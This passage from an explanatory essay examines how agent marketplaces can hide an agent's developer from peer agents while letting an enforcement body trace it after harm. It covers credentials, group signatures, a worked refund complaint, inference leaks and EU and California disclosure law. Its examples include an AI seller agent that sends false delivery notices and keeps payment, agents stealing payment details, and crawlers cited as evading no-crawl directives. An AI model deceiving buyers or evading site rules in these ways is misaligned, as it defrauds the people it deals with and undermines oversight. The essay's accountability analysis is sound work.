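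Del Giudice and colleagues recommend disclosing agents' providers only to the orchestrator, for use in assigning tasks, fixing errors and holding someone accountable. Agents would instead see descriptions of what their peers can do. The experiments support hiding providers' names from peers, because the factions disappeared without labels. They didn't test whether an orchestrator could trace a harmful agent, or whether agents would form factions around the descriptions of ability.

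The proposal suits a company that runs all the agents in one project, since it already knows who developed each one. It suits a marketplace run by P less well, because P could secretly use the names to rank its own customers first. A pseudonym that is unmasked only on proof of harm addresses this by hiding the names from the operator.

### Identifiers, credentials and signatures

All these schemes except full anonymity need a way to refer to an agent. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, and linking it to information that others may need. An investigator could then find out whom to contact after an incident, and a user could check whether a system has a safety certificate. They think identifiers are most worthwhile where a system can have large effects, such as in financial transactions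 or contact with people. The chair market involves financial transactions, and the false tip in Philadelphia involves contact with people.

In the chair market, an identifier could work like this:

1. R registers an agent for a furniture shop. The record gives the shop, R's wrapper version, the base model and its version, and a contact who can shut the agent down.
2. The registrar issues a number for the deployment and a further number each time a new copy starts.
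3. The agent attaches both numbers to every quote and signs it with a secret key, so that no other agent can use its numbers.
4. The purchasing agent checks the signature and saves the numbers with the order.
5. If something goes wrong, someone with permission looks up the record.

Whether this identifier acts as an origin label depends on who can look up what in the last step. If any agent can look up the whole record, it can learn as much from the number as from a header reading "R". But the purchasing agent can't find out whether the seller has insurance if nobody can look up anything.

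Selective disclosure solves this by letting an agent prove one fact from its record without showing the others. Suppose an independent certifier has confirmed that the seller's agent comes from R, runs on a certain model version and has at least $5,000 of insurance. A common method, which uses hashes, takes four steps:

1. The certifier adds a different random number to each fact and puts the result through a hash function, which turns it into a short code that nobody can reverse.
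2. It signs the list of codes and gives the list, the facts and the random numbers to the seller's agent.
3. The seller's agent sends the purchasing agent the signed list, along with the insurance fact and its random number.
4. The purchasing agent hashes that fact itself. If the result is on the list and the certifier's signature is valid, the seller has the insurance.

The random numbers are essential when there are few developers. Without them, the purchasing agent could hash "P", "Q", "R" and "S" and see which code was on the list.

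The certifier's name can also reveal which developer made the seller. If R certifies its own agents, their credentials will carry R's signature, so developers need to share a certifier. This method also shows every buyer the same signed list, which buyers could use like a serial number to link a seller's pseudonyms in different markets. The repeated list doesn't matter within one market if the seller already has a lasting pseudonym there. More advanced credentials prevent linking across markets by producing a new proof each time.

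A credential could also allow recalls to work while origin stays hidden. The seller's agent would prove that its version isn't on the recall list without revealing which version it is. The purchasing agent could then refuse every vulnerable agent, including those built by its own developer, and would have no reason to ask who made the others.

Unlike credentials, group signatures can help a buyer find a seller that has disappeared with its money. The cryptographers David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced them in 1991. Any member of a group can sign a message, and others can confirm that a member signed it, but only an authorised opener can find out which one.

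In a common design, an issuer admits each member and gives it a signing key, and anyone can check signatures with a single public key for the whole group. Each signature contains the signer's identity, encrypted so that only the opener can read it, and a mathematical proof that the identity belongs to a real member who made the signature. The proof prevents signers from encrypting a false identity. Some designs also require the opener to prove that it decrypted an identity correctly, which prevents it from framing an innocent member.

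A plain group signature hides too much for a market, because buyers couldn't tell whether two quotes came from the same seller, and no seller could build a reputation. The marketplace can avoid this by using the group signature only once, at registration. The seller's agent signs its application as a group member, receives a pseudonym, such as 4071, and then signs its messages with an ordinary key for that pseudonym. The marketplace should choose a group signature scheme that reveals when the same member applies twice, or a dishonest seller could obtain several pseudonyms.

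### One complaint, from the pseudonym to the company

Suppose the purchasing agent orders twenty chairs from seller 4071 at $160 each and pays $3,200. The seller's agent sends a delivery notice, but no chairs arrive. The complaint could go through these steps:

1. The purchasing agent sends the enforcement body the quote, the payment receipt and the delivery notice. The body checks the signatures, which prove that the messages came from the holder of 4071's key.
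2. The delivery company confirms that the tracking number doesn't exist.
3. A panel that knows the seller only as 4071 finds that the buyer has suffered harm, and refunds the $3,200 from the seller's deposit.
4. The panel sends its finding and 4071's original application to the opener. The opener checks that the finding is genuine, decrypts the identity in the group signature and proves that the result is correct.
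5. The result leads to the registration record, which names the shop, R's wrapper version and the base model.
6. An investigator compares similar agents to find the cause.

The comparison might show 18 false delivery notices in 3,000 orders from shops that use R's latest wrapper, and two in 3,000 from shops that use R's previous wrapper with the same base model. That would point strongly to R's update as the cause. If false notices came only from this one shop, the investigator would look at the shop's own instructions first. If they came from all developers' agents built on one base model, the model's developer would be accountable for them.

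R now has to withdraw the update, and the body can bill R instead of the shop for the refund. The shop learns why its agent misbehaved. The office manager can learn R's name too if they want to claim for other losses, such as the cost of hiring chairs for a meeting. Other buyers' agents see only that 4071 is suspended and, later, that it is trading again.

The panel has to reach its finding before anyone opens the pseudonym. Otherwise, P could learn which sellers use R's agents by filing a weak complaint against each of them. Emergencies should be an exception. If an agent is stealing payment details, the body may need to contact its developer within minutes, and could review the decision afterwards.

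### Where hiding and tracing break down

The opener is an obvious target because if P gains control of it, P can identify every seller that R built, while R can't identify P's. The rules for a neutral enforcement body apply here too, but designers can also split the key among five holders so that any three can open a pseudonym together. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of falling under someone's control, the chance that at least three do is about 0.12%. The chances won't be independent if the same company funds all five holders.

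Splitting the key doesn't protect the registration records, which a hacker could steal directly. A leak would also be hard to reverse, because buyers' agents would remember what they had read. The registrar could encrypt each record so that the key holders have to unlock it as well, and publish how many they open so that unusual activity stands out.

A small pool of developers makes origin easy to guess. Suppose that of the 200 sellers, P built 80, Q 60, R 40 and S 20. A buyer that always guesses P will be right 40% of the time. Now suppose the buyer asks for proof of $1 million in insurance. All of P's sellers have this coverage, but only 12 of Q's do and none of the others. A seller that can provide the proof has an 87% chance of being P's (80 of 92). A marketplace should therefore allow such requests only for facts that are common among several developers' agents, and use broad categories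 such as "at least $5,000".

Lasting pseudonyms also reveal more over time, even if the agents' writing style doesn't give them away. For example, 90% of R's sellers might change how they lay out their quotes on the day of each R update, compared with 10% of other sellers. A buyer that starts with a 25% estimate that R built seller 4071 should then raise it to 75% if the seller's layout changes on the day of one update, 96% after two, and over 99% after three. This assumes the coincidences are independent.

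The registrar could limit this by giving sellers new pseudonyms every few months and carrying their records over. Because the registrar knows both names, a cheat can't use the change to escape a bad record. The transferred record has to be approximate, for instance "more than 50 orders, over 95% correct". If seller 4071 disappears with 212 orders and a score of 96.4%, and a new seller appears the next day with the same figures, it will be obvious that they are the same seller.

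On the open web, no orchestrator assigns pseudonyms or holds records, and existing methods identify the developer directly. ChatGPT's agent signs its requests using Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, according to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. The website checks the signature against a key that the agent's operator has published. The signature is much better evidence of origin than a user-agent string, which any program can copy, and it would have helped the Philadelphia police. But because nobody can fake it, a store can also use it to exclude one company's agents accurately.

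In Privacy Pass, an existing internet standard, an issuer that a website trusts gives visitors tokens to show that they have passed a check. Neither the issuer nor the site can tell from a token who a visitor is. A store could use such tokens to limit traffic from badly behaved agents, but they wouldn't help it trace a fraud because there is no opener who can identify a token's holder.

Group signatures could in principle hide an agent's origin from its peers while keeping it traceable, but someone would have to run the issuer and the opener for the whole web. Stores would also have to accept agents without knowing their developers. Amazon would have little reason to agree, since it wants to decide which companies' agents may shop there. A regulator could require large platforms to accept such credentials, or the developers of the most popular assistants could adopt them together, so that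 a store that refused them would lose many customers.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

Current law mostly requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, or to tell consumers and regulators who is responsible for a product. It rarely requires an agent to disclose its developer to other agents.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known example. Since 2 August 2026, companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people have had to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article also requires AI systems to mark the text, images and other content they generate in a way that software can detect. Under amendments EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, systems already on the market in August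 had until 2 December to meet this second requirement.

Neither duty requires a company to name the model or its developer to the person on the other side. If R's agent emails a clerk at a chair factory, the clerk should learn that an AI is writing but needn't learn that R built it. If the agent deals only with P's purchasing agent, the duty to inform people doesn't apply. Article 50 is therefore compatible with hiding origin from other agents. California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, is similar. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote, but it doesn't require anyone to name the bot's maker.

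Other rules send information about origin to those who need it to do their jobs. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build products on them, and to the EU's AI Office if it asks. R could therefore learn the limits of the model its wrapper uses without the competitors of R's customers seeing the same documents. Developers of many open-weight models are exempt from this requirement.

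The EU's Digital Services Act already requires most online marketplaces that serve consumers to obtain a trader's name, address and payment details before letting it sell, and to keep them for six months after the trader leaves. They must also show consumers the trader's name and contact details. The office manager in the chair market isn't a consumer, but a marketplace could still show the manager the shop's name while showing the purchasing agent a pseudonym. It would have to add the developer and model version to its records, because the Act covers the seller's identity but not the software the seller uses.

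The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closest to a rule that reveals origin once harm is proven. It applies to products, including AI and other software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person can't identify a manufacturer or another responsible company in the EU, they can ask the distributor to name one. A distributor that doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month can become liable itself. This gives every company in the chain a reason to keep records of where its software came from. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help an office manager who paid $3,200 for chairs that never arrived.
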